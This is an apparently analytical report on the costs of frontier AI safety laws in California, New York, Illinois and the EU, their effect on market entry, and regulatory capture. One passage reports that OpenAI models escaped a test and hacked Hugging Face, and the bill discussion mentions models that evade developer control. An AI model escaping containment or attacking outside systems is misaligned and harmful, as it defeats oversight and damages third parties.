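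## What safety rules cost frontier AI developers

Four main laws now impose safety duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, although its most demanding duties begin a year later. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the four, and the European Commission began enforcing its rules for advanced models in August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

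### What the laws require

The main duties in the state laws apply only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations, regardless of revenue.

California requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside experts and protects its model weights. The company must follow its own framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The law does not say how safe a model must be, so a developer partly chooses its own compliance cost and has a reason to promise little.

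The company must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any risks it has assessed from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Complying with a second state's law adds little work. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and model reports. New York allows only 72 hours for most incident reports, but a company that meets this deadline will also meet California's. New York also makes large developers register and share the cost of regulating them.

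Illinois imposes similar duties and requires an annual audit from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

The EU regulates what developers do as well as what they disclose. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate security. Under the Code, a developer writes one company-wide framework and a detailed report for each model, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The developer has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and should not release a model that exceeds that level. Outside experts must also evaluate each new model, unless it is at least as safe as an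 earlier one or the developer cannot find suitable experts.

| Duty | Where it applies | How the cost grows | Did leading companies already do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All four laws | Fixed | Mostly |
| Report on each model | All four laws | With the number of models | Mostly |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | EU; the states require developers to disclose their approach | With the number of models | Some did |
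| Outside evaluation of models | EU Code | With the number of models | Sometimes |
| Annual compliance audit | Illinois | Mostly fixed | Rarely |
| Protection of model weights | EU; the states hold developers to their published practices | Partly fixed, partly with the amount of computing equipment | Basic measures |
| Incident reports | All four laws | Fixed, plus some growth with sales | Not as a legal duty |
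| Registration and fees | New York and Illinois | Fixed for the regulator, shared among developers | No |
| Channels for staff concerns | California, Illinois and the EU Code | Mostly fixed | Unclear |

Only incident reporting and the related monitoring are likely to cost much more as sales grow. A developer with more customers will have more incidents to investigate.

### How much of the work is new

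*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared a draft of the Code with documents from more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. A company can use a system card to meet New York's model-reporting duty, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

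But a relevant passage may cover only part of what the Code requires, or describe a promise the company has not kept. CSET considers the Code far more demanding than industry practice. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as biological terrorism. The EU's rules therefore probably required real work even from some large developers, while the state laws mostly turned existing promises into legal duties.

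A law that requires what leading companies already do costs them very little, but it affects competition because a newcomer that has never built a testing team has to pay for the whole team. An estimate of the extra cost to existing developers can therefore be accurate and still understate the cost of entry.

### Estimates of the cost

The best-known estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which calculated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's proposal for the AI Act. That proposal was the strictest under discussion while the EU was still negotiating the law.

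| Training operations | Investment per model | Compliance cost per model | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, but the compliance cost rises only 72%, so compliance is close to a fixed cost.

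The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would take five people three months of full-time work. Three were legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two were researchers on €424,906, the highest advertised salary it found. It assumed that larger models would take longer to evaluate, up to 5.3 months at 10²⁶ operations. It also assumed that outside experts would charge $3,000 a day and that the largest models would have a 90% chance of needing a second external evaluation. Technical documents and a quality management system added €360,000 per model.

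Some of these assumptions are generous, but the estimate excludes safety work that companies were already doing, including the work of their teams for finding dangerous behaviour. The Future Society was also taking a side in the negotiations: it recommended stricter binding rules for models trained with 10²⁴ operations and was confident that they would not hinder innovation.

The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, although a developer can rent them or reuse them for another model. It also assumed that every developer spent €41 million on staff, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. This staff spending makes up more than two thirds of the investment in a 10²⁴ model. If a small developer spent €5 million on staff, compliance costs would rise from 1.34% to about 3.3% of its investment.

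Other estimates put compliance at a much larger share of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites figures of up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for complying with the EU's AI Act. These figures concern AI projects in general, many of which are far smaller than a frontier model. If both figures described the same project, it would cost only about €2.4 million to develop. The €400,000 is also less than half of The Future Society's lowest estimate.

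In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that governments underestimate compliance costs. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with several rules. California officially estimated that a privacy risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure.

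The most relevant rule in the comparison was a federal proposal that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. ChatGPT predicted 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Two of the three predictions were close to the official figure, so the comparison gives little reason to think the government greatly underestimated the work.

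Chatbot estimates are also poor evidence of what a company would spend, because nobody has checked them against real compliance records. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the chatbots' answers as a rough check. He cites a government review that found large errors in official estimates, some too high and some too low.

Even the highest estimate is small for a frontier developer. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart mentions, the 1,140 hours Claude estimated would cost about $450,000. He also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. That range equals exactly 5,000 hours at $114 to $163.10 an hour, so she may have attributed the whole industry's hours to a single company.

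Official figures for the newer state laws mostly cover the government's own spending. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants to enforce the law, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). New York has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but the statute does not set a fee. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state will divide its costs among the companies covered, so each will pay more if fewer register.

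CSET reports that Mistral, a French developer much smaller than Google, supported the EU's Code along with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral evidently did not think the Code would ruin it. However, refusing to sign would not have exempted it from the AI Act, so it may have considered the Code the cheaper way to comply. Meta refused to sign and still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

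### The burden on three developers

The calculation below updates The Future Society's estimate for three hypothetical companies. It uses a year's total budget, which avoids charging the full price of reusable chips to one model. All the figures are assumptions or are calculated from assumptions.

| | Leader | Well-funded challenger | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $15 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
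| New models a year | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Extra evaluations, per model | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| Framework, documents and reports | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Share of regulators' costs | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| New testing team | None | $8 million | $2 million |
| Total cost a year | $10.8 million | $14.2 million | $4.6 million |
| Share of budget | 0.07% | 1.4% | 46% |

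The leader's budget is probably too low, since OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026 and must be spending more than that. The challenger has revenue just above $500 million and trains models using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the state laws cover it in full. The small developer spends $6 million on training and $4 million on everything else. The $6 million matches the reported cost of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, although CSIS notes that the total computing cost behind it seems to have been much higher.

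Evaluation and document costs are double The Future Society's estimates, to allow for higher pay and harder tests since 2023. They are converted to dollars at its rate of about $1.08 to the euro. Document costs are counted once a year for the whole company because it can reuse most of the work. New York and Illinois are each assumed to spend $2 million a year on regulation, as California expected to, with five companies splitting the total equally. If only two companies were covered, each would pay $2 million a year instead of $0.8 million. The leader is assumed to have a testing team already, while the challenger hires 20 specialists and the small developer hires five, at $400,000 each.

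Current duties are unlikely to keep the challenger out of the market. In the free-entry model, they would do so only if the company had less than $14.2 million a year left after all its other costs, a very thin margin for a company spending $1 billion a year. Even if compliance cost 3.5 times the estimate, it would take up only about 5% of the challenger's budget.

The same duties could easily deter the small developer, but current laws mostly exempt it. Its revenue is far below the threshold in the state laws, and its model, trained with 10²⁴ operations, is below the threshold for the EU's safety duties. It would face only the EU's basic rules on technical documents and copyright, which are lighter for some open-source models. The 46% is therefore a possible burden under a law that applied the full duties to everyone, and is much larger than the developer's burden today.

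The challenger pays more in total than the leader, even though it releases half as many models, because it has to hire a new testing team. Any careful developer might want such a team anyway. If the challenger would have hired the team without a law, its extra cost falls to $6.2 million, or 0.6% of its budget.

### Which costlier measures could deter entry

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed measures that go well beyond current duties. The next table adds each one separately to the three developers' costs. All the figures are rough assumptions, and the security figures are especially uncertain.

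| Added measure | Leader | Well-funded challenger | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | $2 million (0.01%) | $2 million (0.2%) | $2 million (20%) |
| Security against theft by states | $1.1 billion (7%) | $167 million (17%) | Incompatible with open weights |
| One month's wait for approval | $125 million (0.8%) | $8 million (0.8%) | $0.8 million (8%) |
| Six months' wait for approval | $750 million (5%) | $50 million (5%) | $5 million (50%) |
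| Compulsory insurance | $10 million (0.07%) | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (100%) |

The audit figure comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors test a system for a few weeks and largely trust what the company tells them, at a cost of $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, they spend months gathering their own evidence, which might cost $1 million or more. The table assumes a $1 million fee plus $1 million in the developer's staff time.

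Audits at the two highest levels would cost several million dollars a year and could detect many attempts to deceive the auditor, but they are not yet technically feasible. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate such audits, describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but even $10 million a year would be only 1% of the challenger's budget. An audit of compliance with the Illinois law may cost less, since it need not examine the developer's whole business.

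A shortage of auditors could be a bigger problem for newcomers than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly without lowering standards. If supply grows too slowly, auditors may serve their existing clients first, and a newcomer could have to wait to show that it complies.

#### Security against theft by states

Security could cost far more. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for resisting the world's most capable state hackers. It corresponds to the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined in 2024. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were between the second and third levels. Other RAND work, on protecting AI research secrets, found that measures at the lower levels resemble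 practices most frontier developers may already follow.

The highest level requires a different kind of facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built data centres that keep systems strictly separate and use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The table assumes that this security adds 10% to spending on computing, plus a fixed $100 million a year for secure facilities and staff. Computing makes up two thirds of each budget.

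Under these assumptions, security takes 17% of the challenger's budget, which could plausibly make investors withdraw. Most of the disadvantage comes from the fixed cost. If that were $10 million, the challenger would spend about 8% of its budget on security and the leader about 7%. A cloud company could achieve a similar reduction by building a secure data centre and sharing the cost among its customers. The challenger might then depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have their own interests in the AI market.

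Newcomers could have one advantage in data centre security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A company planning its first data centre could do this, while an incumbent might have to rebuild several. The advantage would be small for newcomers that rent their computing power.

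A rule requiring developers to protect model weights from theft would amount to a ban on open weights if it continued to apply after release, because published weights cannot be protected. If it applied only before release, developers could still publish their weights.

#### Approval before release

A developer with nothing else to sell spends a twelfth of its annual budget, about 8%, during each month it waits for approval. The leader and challenger have existing models to sell, so their cost in the table is only the extra revenue they miss, assumed to equal 10% of their budgets over a year.

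This makes the challenger look better off than a newcomer with the same budget but no product, which would spend $83 million during a one-month wait and $500 million during a six-month one. A long approval process could therefore deter an entrant that could easily afford the tests themselves.

A short testing process might cause little delay. The EU's Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and a developer can use that month to finish its own tests. According to CSIS, five large developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) already have voluntary agreements to let the American government test their models before release. If the tests became compulsory, these companies would have the advantage of already knowing the process, as experienced drug companies did with the FDA.

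#### Liability

Liability costs depend on the chance of harm and on whether the developer can pay. Suppose each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. A leading developer that can pay in full has an expected cost of $1 million a year. A small developer with $10 million in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected cost is $10,000 a year. Ordinary liability may therefore deter small developers less than a fixed duty would, but it also gives them less reason to be careful.

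Compulsory insurance would reverse this. If the law required $1 billion of cover and insurers charged 1%, the premium would be $10 million a year. That would be negligible for the leader and probably affordable for the challenger, but it would equal the small developer's entire budget. The actual premium could be much higher for a company with no safety record. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurers won't sell the cover, the requirement would keep out every developer that could not set aside $1 billion of its own.

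## Which rules favour incumbents, and who lobbies for them

Duties that would take 0.07% of a leading developer's budget could take 46% of a small one's, so a law's effect on competition depends heavily on which companies it covers. California and New York define a frontier developer as a company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has more than $500 million in revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a rich company cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

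In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck points out that some duties apply regardless of a company's revenue. A frontier developer with no sales must still publish a report on each frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. But it doesn't need a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek fines for missing reports only from large developers.

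### Revenue, spending and computing power

A revenue threshold favours new companies, because they owe the full duties only once they have the sales to pay for them. It is weaker on safety, because revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the world's most capable model and still owe few duties that the state can enforce. A company just below the threshold might also limit its sales to stay there, as some banks limited their assets, but few would turn away much business to save $14.2 million a year. That is the cost to the well-funded challenger in the earlier example, including a new testing team.

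In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They set the threshold high partly to spare startups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. They also want the duties to apply to the whole company, since some dangers don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

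The next table applies four possible thresholds to four invented companies.

| Company | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ operations alone | $1 billion R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader ($10 billion revenue, $12 billion R&D, 5 × 10²⁶ operations) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lab with no product (no revenue, $2 billion R&D, 2 × 10²⁶ operations) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
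| Efficient challenger ($800 million revenue, $900 million R&D, 6 × 10²⁵ operations) | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Startup ($5 million revenue, $60 million R&D, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |

None of the four covers both the lab and the challenger while exempting the startup. A law could do this by combining two of them, covering any company that either spent $1 billion on R&D or had both $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

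### What a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses

A compute threshold favours developers that train efficiently, whatever their size. It works as a safety measure only if dangerous models need a lot of computing power to train, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted in July 2025 that they do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, was better at coding than many larger models but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers can also count operations in several ways, for example by leaving out a failed training run or the generation of artificial training data, and a company near the threshold has a reason to choose a method that keeps it below.

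Anthropic provided stronger evidence in December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reports, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that he said one of the year's most serious incidents fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

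Anthropic is still subject to the state laws if it has even one model above the threshold. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that the company's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold. But the duties that concern individual models apply only to those above it. Anthropic would not have to publish a report on a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and California only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. The threshold therefore works better for deciding which companies to regulate than for identifying which of their models are dangerous.

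The threshold may also become worse at identifying companies as methods become more efficient. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and estimates that newer methods need about a third as many. If he is right, a newcomer using those methods could match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ operations, and with one more improvement could do so below the threshold. These figures are one commenter's guesses, but any steady gain in efficiency would eventually have the same result. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

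Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks objects to this because leading models use about 10²⁷, roughly 100 times more. McCandlish's figures suggest that most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of Anthropic's threshold, so a law limited to models near 10²⁷ would miss most of them.

Sacks has a stronger case about startups. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. Some startups can already afford that, and more will be able to as chips improve. But if the law kept California's revenue test, companies with less than $500 million in revenue would remain exempt from the full duties. Whether a law reaches startups therefore depends more on that test than on whether the compute threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶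 operations.

Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, could replace computing power as the measure of which models a rule covers. It would catch an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold misses. However, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the trend in pretraining loss for Anthropic's models, after OpenAI had published its own. Both companies are considering loss as a way to limit the pace of development.

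### The gap left by a small-firm exemption

An exemption for small companies is risky if one of them can build a dangerous model. The full duties would cost the small open-weight developer in the earlier example about $4.6 million a year. California counts $1 billion of damage from a single incident as a catastrophe. The duties would justify their cost if they reduced the developer's annual chance of causing that much damage by 0.46 percentage points, or about 1 in 220. For a pandemic that cost $100 billion, a reduction of about 1 in 22,000 would be enough.

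Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the calculation leaves out the harm to customers if the developer closes. But it suggests that the exemption is easiest to defend for developers well behind the frontier, whose models add little to what anyone can already download. It is much harder to defend for a small developer that has caught up, especially one that publishes its weights, which it cannot take back.

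Publicly funded testing could narrow the gap without driving small developers out. A government agency could test 50 models a year for $50 million, at the $1 million per model assumed earlier for a small developer's evaluations. Small companies would benefit most, because $1 million is a tenth of the small developer's budget but negligible for a leader. However, safety would depend on the agency's funding and skill, and developers would have less reason to build their own testing teams.

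The tests would probably have to be compulsory. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only when a model has a dangerous capability, developers will have an incentive not to look for one. Having an agency run the tests itself would remove that incentive, provided the agency could find out which models existed.

### Procedures, results and permission

California requires large developers to cover ten topics in their safety frameworks. Complying with a prescribed procedure like this is mostly a fixed cost, so it favours incumbents, although a newcomer knows what it has to do. If a rule instead sets a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, a small company can look for a cheaper way to achieve it, but a regulator may have no reliable way to measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Neither California nor New York requires any specific test, so a developer could satisfy much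 of either state's law with careful documents even if its safeguards were weak.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this problem. A supplier of AI must disclose a certain amount about its product before customers will buy it. It discloses exactly that much, because more would cost money and give regulators more evidence against it. It then decides how much effort, e, to put into reducing harm:

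e = (λF/k) × (H + Δ)

λF is the size of the penalty and k is the cost of effort. H measures how much the supplier's own disclosures and its customers' monitoring expose it to the penalty, and Δ is the added exposure from independent audits.

In the example, λF/k is 1 and the chance of harm is 0.6 − e. Customers for whom switching suppliers is expensive gain little from monitoring, so H is only 0.23, and the chance of harm is 37% even though the supplier has met the formal requirement. If customers can switch more easily, H rises to 0.33 and the chance of harm falls to 27%. An audit exposure of 0.42 would eliminate the harm even if switching remained expensive. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a law enforced by checking documents is most lenient towards established suppliers whose customers can't easily leave.

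Exemptions for existing models favour incumbents more directly, because a newcomer's first model has to pass tests that its rivals' existing models did not have to pass. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The advantage fades as old models become obsolete, unless developers can keep it by presenting a new model as an update. Meanwhile, people keep using models that nobody has tested to the new standard.

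Requiring approval before release is the safest option, since a regulator can stop a dangerous model before it reaches the public. It is also hardest on newcomers, which may have no other product to sell while they wait and no record with the regulator. A deadline like the FDA's old 60-day rule would help them, but an overworked AI regulator might then let a harmful model through by missing the deadline. Lawmakers could instead allow releases without prior approval and let the government block a model it believes to be dangerous. Most developers would then avoid the wait, but the government may act too late if a model's weights are already public.

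### How to recognise regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which sets out the best-known theory of capture, argues that industries often seek regulation because the state can give them things they could not get for themselves, including subsidies, protection from new competitors and restrictions on substitute products. Politicians provide these in return for votes and money. Small groups have an advantage in getting such rules. If a rule transfers $500 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies, each company gains $100 million and has a strong reason to lobby, while each customer loses $5, which is hardly worth the time it takes to find out about the rule.

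An incumbent's support for a safety law fits both this theory and a sincere belief that AI is dangerous. Suppose the two motives are equally likely, and that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of self-interested ones would support an easily met duty to publish a safety framework. A company's support would then raise the probability that it is sincere from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose that 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of self-interested ones would support a law that lets the government stop their own best model. Support for that law would raise the probability from 50% to 86%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a company's support for a law is better evidence of its motives when the law could hurt its business.

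A company's position on exemptions also helps show its motives. A company that wants to exclude competitors should try to extend a law to small developers, while one worried about catastrophes might accept an exemption for companies far from the frontier. A company's motives may also show in its position on rules for substitutes and its response to rules that threaten its own products.

Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. A more specific accusation against the leading companies concerns open-weight models, which are substitutes for their paid products. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open weights. OpenAI and Google joined days later, but Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not. Anthropic says it opposes a ban, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's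 Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the restrictions it does favour would remove what makes the models useful.

This fits Stigler's theory better than support for SB 53 does, because open-weight developers are among Anthropic's cheapest competitors. It is still not decisive, because a company worried about misuse would also single out models that nobody can recall after release, and Nvidia has its own commercial interest, since people need chips to run open models.

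SB 53 largely exempts small companies, so Anthropic's support for it is poor evidence of an attempt to exclude them. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But Anthropic could accept the added duties whether or not it was sincere, because extra evaluations for four more models, at $2.3 million per model, would cost about $9 million a year, or 0.06% of the leader's budget in the earlier example.

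OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This does not fit a simple account of regulatory capture, because if OpenAI had expected the law to protect it from competitors, it should have supported it from the start. The hack may have changed the company's view of the danger, or the company may have wanted to repair its reputation.

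The industry has also spent heavily against regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. The group later campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many startups, so its opposition is consistent with the claim that safety rules hurt them. But people with a stake in a leading developer also paid to fight such rules, so it is doubtful that incumbents in general saw the rules as protection from competition.

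### Anthropic's draft bill

Accusations of capture came up again in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time, many of the critics were AI safety advocates, who thought the bill was too weak.

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after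 a safety backlash* (2026).

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Cheap audits would suit startups, while licensing evaluators could raise prices and create a shortage. But an audit that any developer can pass does little for safety, so self-certification would be a poor way to help startups.

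Hashim's other main objection is to how a court would decide whether to block a model. The court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer and its users, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would not let the Commerce Department set standards later. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developers' control.

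Incumbents can also gain from a federal law that replaces strict state laws, a benefit that the usual account of barriers to entry leaves out. In the earlier example, a six-month delay to its new models cost the leader about $750 million. If strict state laws created a 10% chance of such a delay each year, their expected cost to the leader would be $75 million a year. A federal law that replaced them and reduced the chance to 1% would save the leader $67.5 million a year, about six times its entire compliance bill of $10.8 million. The well-funded challenger would save $4.5 million. Both companies would gain without any competitor leaving the market, so measured concentration would not change. The public would be at greater risk, because a dangerous model would be more likely to stay on sale.

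There may have been another motive for the draft's terms. Hashim sees them as the work of a company trying to protect itself after unfair treatment by the executive branch. A requirement to go to court would help it do that and would also protect small developers from arbitrary officials, but it would slow justified blocks too.

Anthropic has defended the bill and promised to change it. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, told critics that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's proposals as a bill, and that the definition of a blockable risk came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but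 agreed that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses it. He also promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply at length and rejects most of it. Cimino compared blocking a model to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that the evaluator, which the developer chooses, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

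Later in October, Anthropic told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Anthropic gives up more by taking this position than by supporting published frameworks, and the position conflicts with the draft's limits on the states. It would be stronger evidence of sincerity if Anthropic had taken it before the criticism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that he had not read the draft and that his team went beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

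A company's position on the strictest proposals in Congress, such as requiring approval before release, would reveal more about its motives, because they could delay or limit its own best models. An approval requirement could still entrench the leading companies, so interpreting a company's support for a strict bill also requires checking whom the bill covers and how long newcomers would have to wait for approval.

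### Antitrust relief for safety cooperation

Developers could also agree on safety limits among themselves, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, which might include a joint decision to delay new models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a method that relies less on a formal agreement. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would individually adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

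With antitrust relief, companies could cooperate on safety without fear of a lawsuit, but an agreement to slow down can also be very profitable. In the earlier example of a spending race, four companies each spend $9.375 billion a year to win customers from one another. If all four agreed to halve their spending, their market shares would stay the same and each would save about $4.7 billion a year. Customers would get less capable models, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether the companies had acted out of caution or for profit.

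The risk of antitrust relief depends on what it covers. Letting companies share incident reports and test methods would help them avoid one another's mistakes and give them little opportunity to restrict competition. Letting them agree on release dates or training budgets could do more for safety, but such an agreement would be much closer to a cartel. If the government set the limits instead, the companies would not need an agreement, and smaller competitors would have a chance to object.

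## Whether fewer competitors would race less

If safety rules leave fewer companies at the frontier, those that remain may face less pressure to race. Nobody has seen an AI race end, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and a few experiments. In most of the models, a race with fewer competitors is safer. The size of the difference depends on how close the remaining rivals are, what the winner gains and whether one company's caution can prevent a disaster.

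### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A less capable team can therefore beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

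A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill matters. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest, and when µ is 10, it helps a tenth as much as that move.

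In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team expects to gain εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), which gives

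risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

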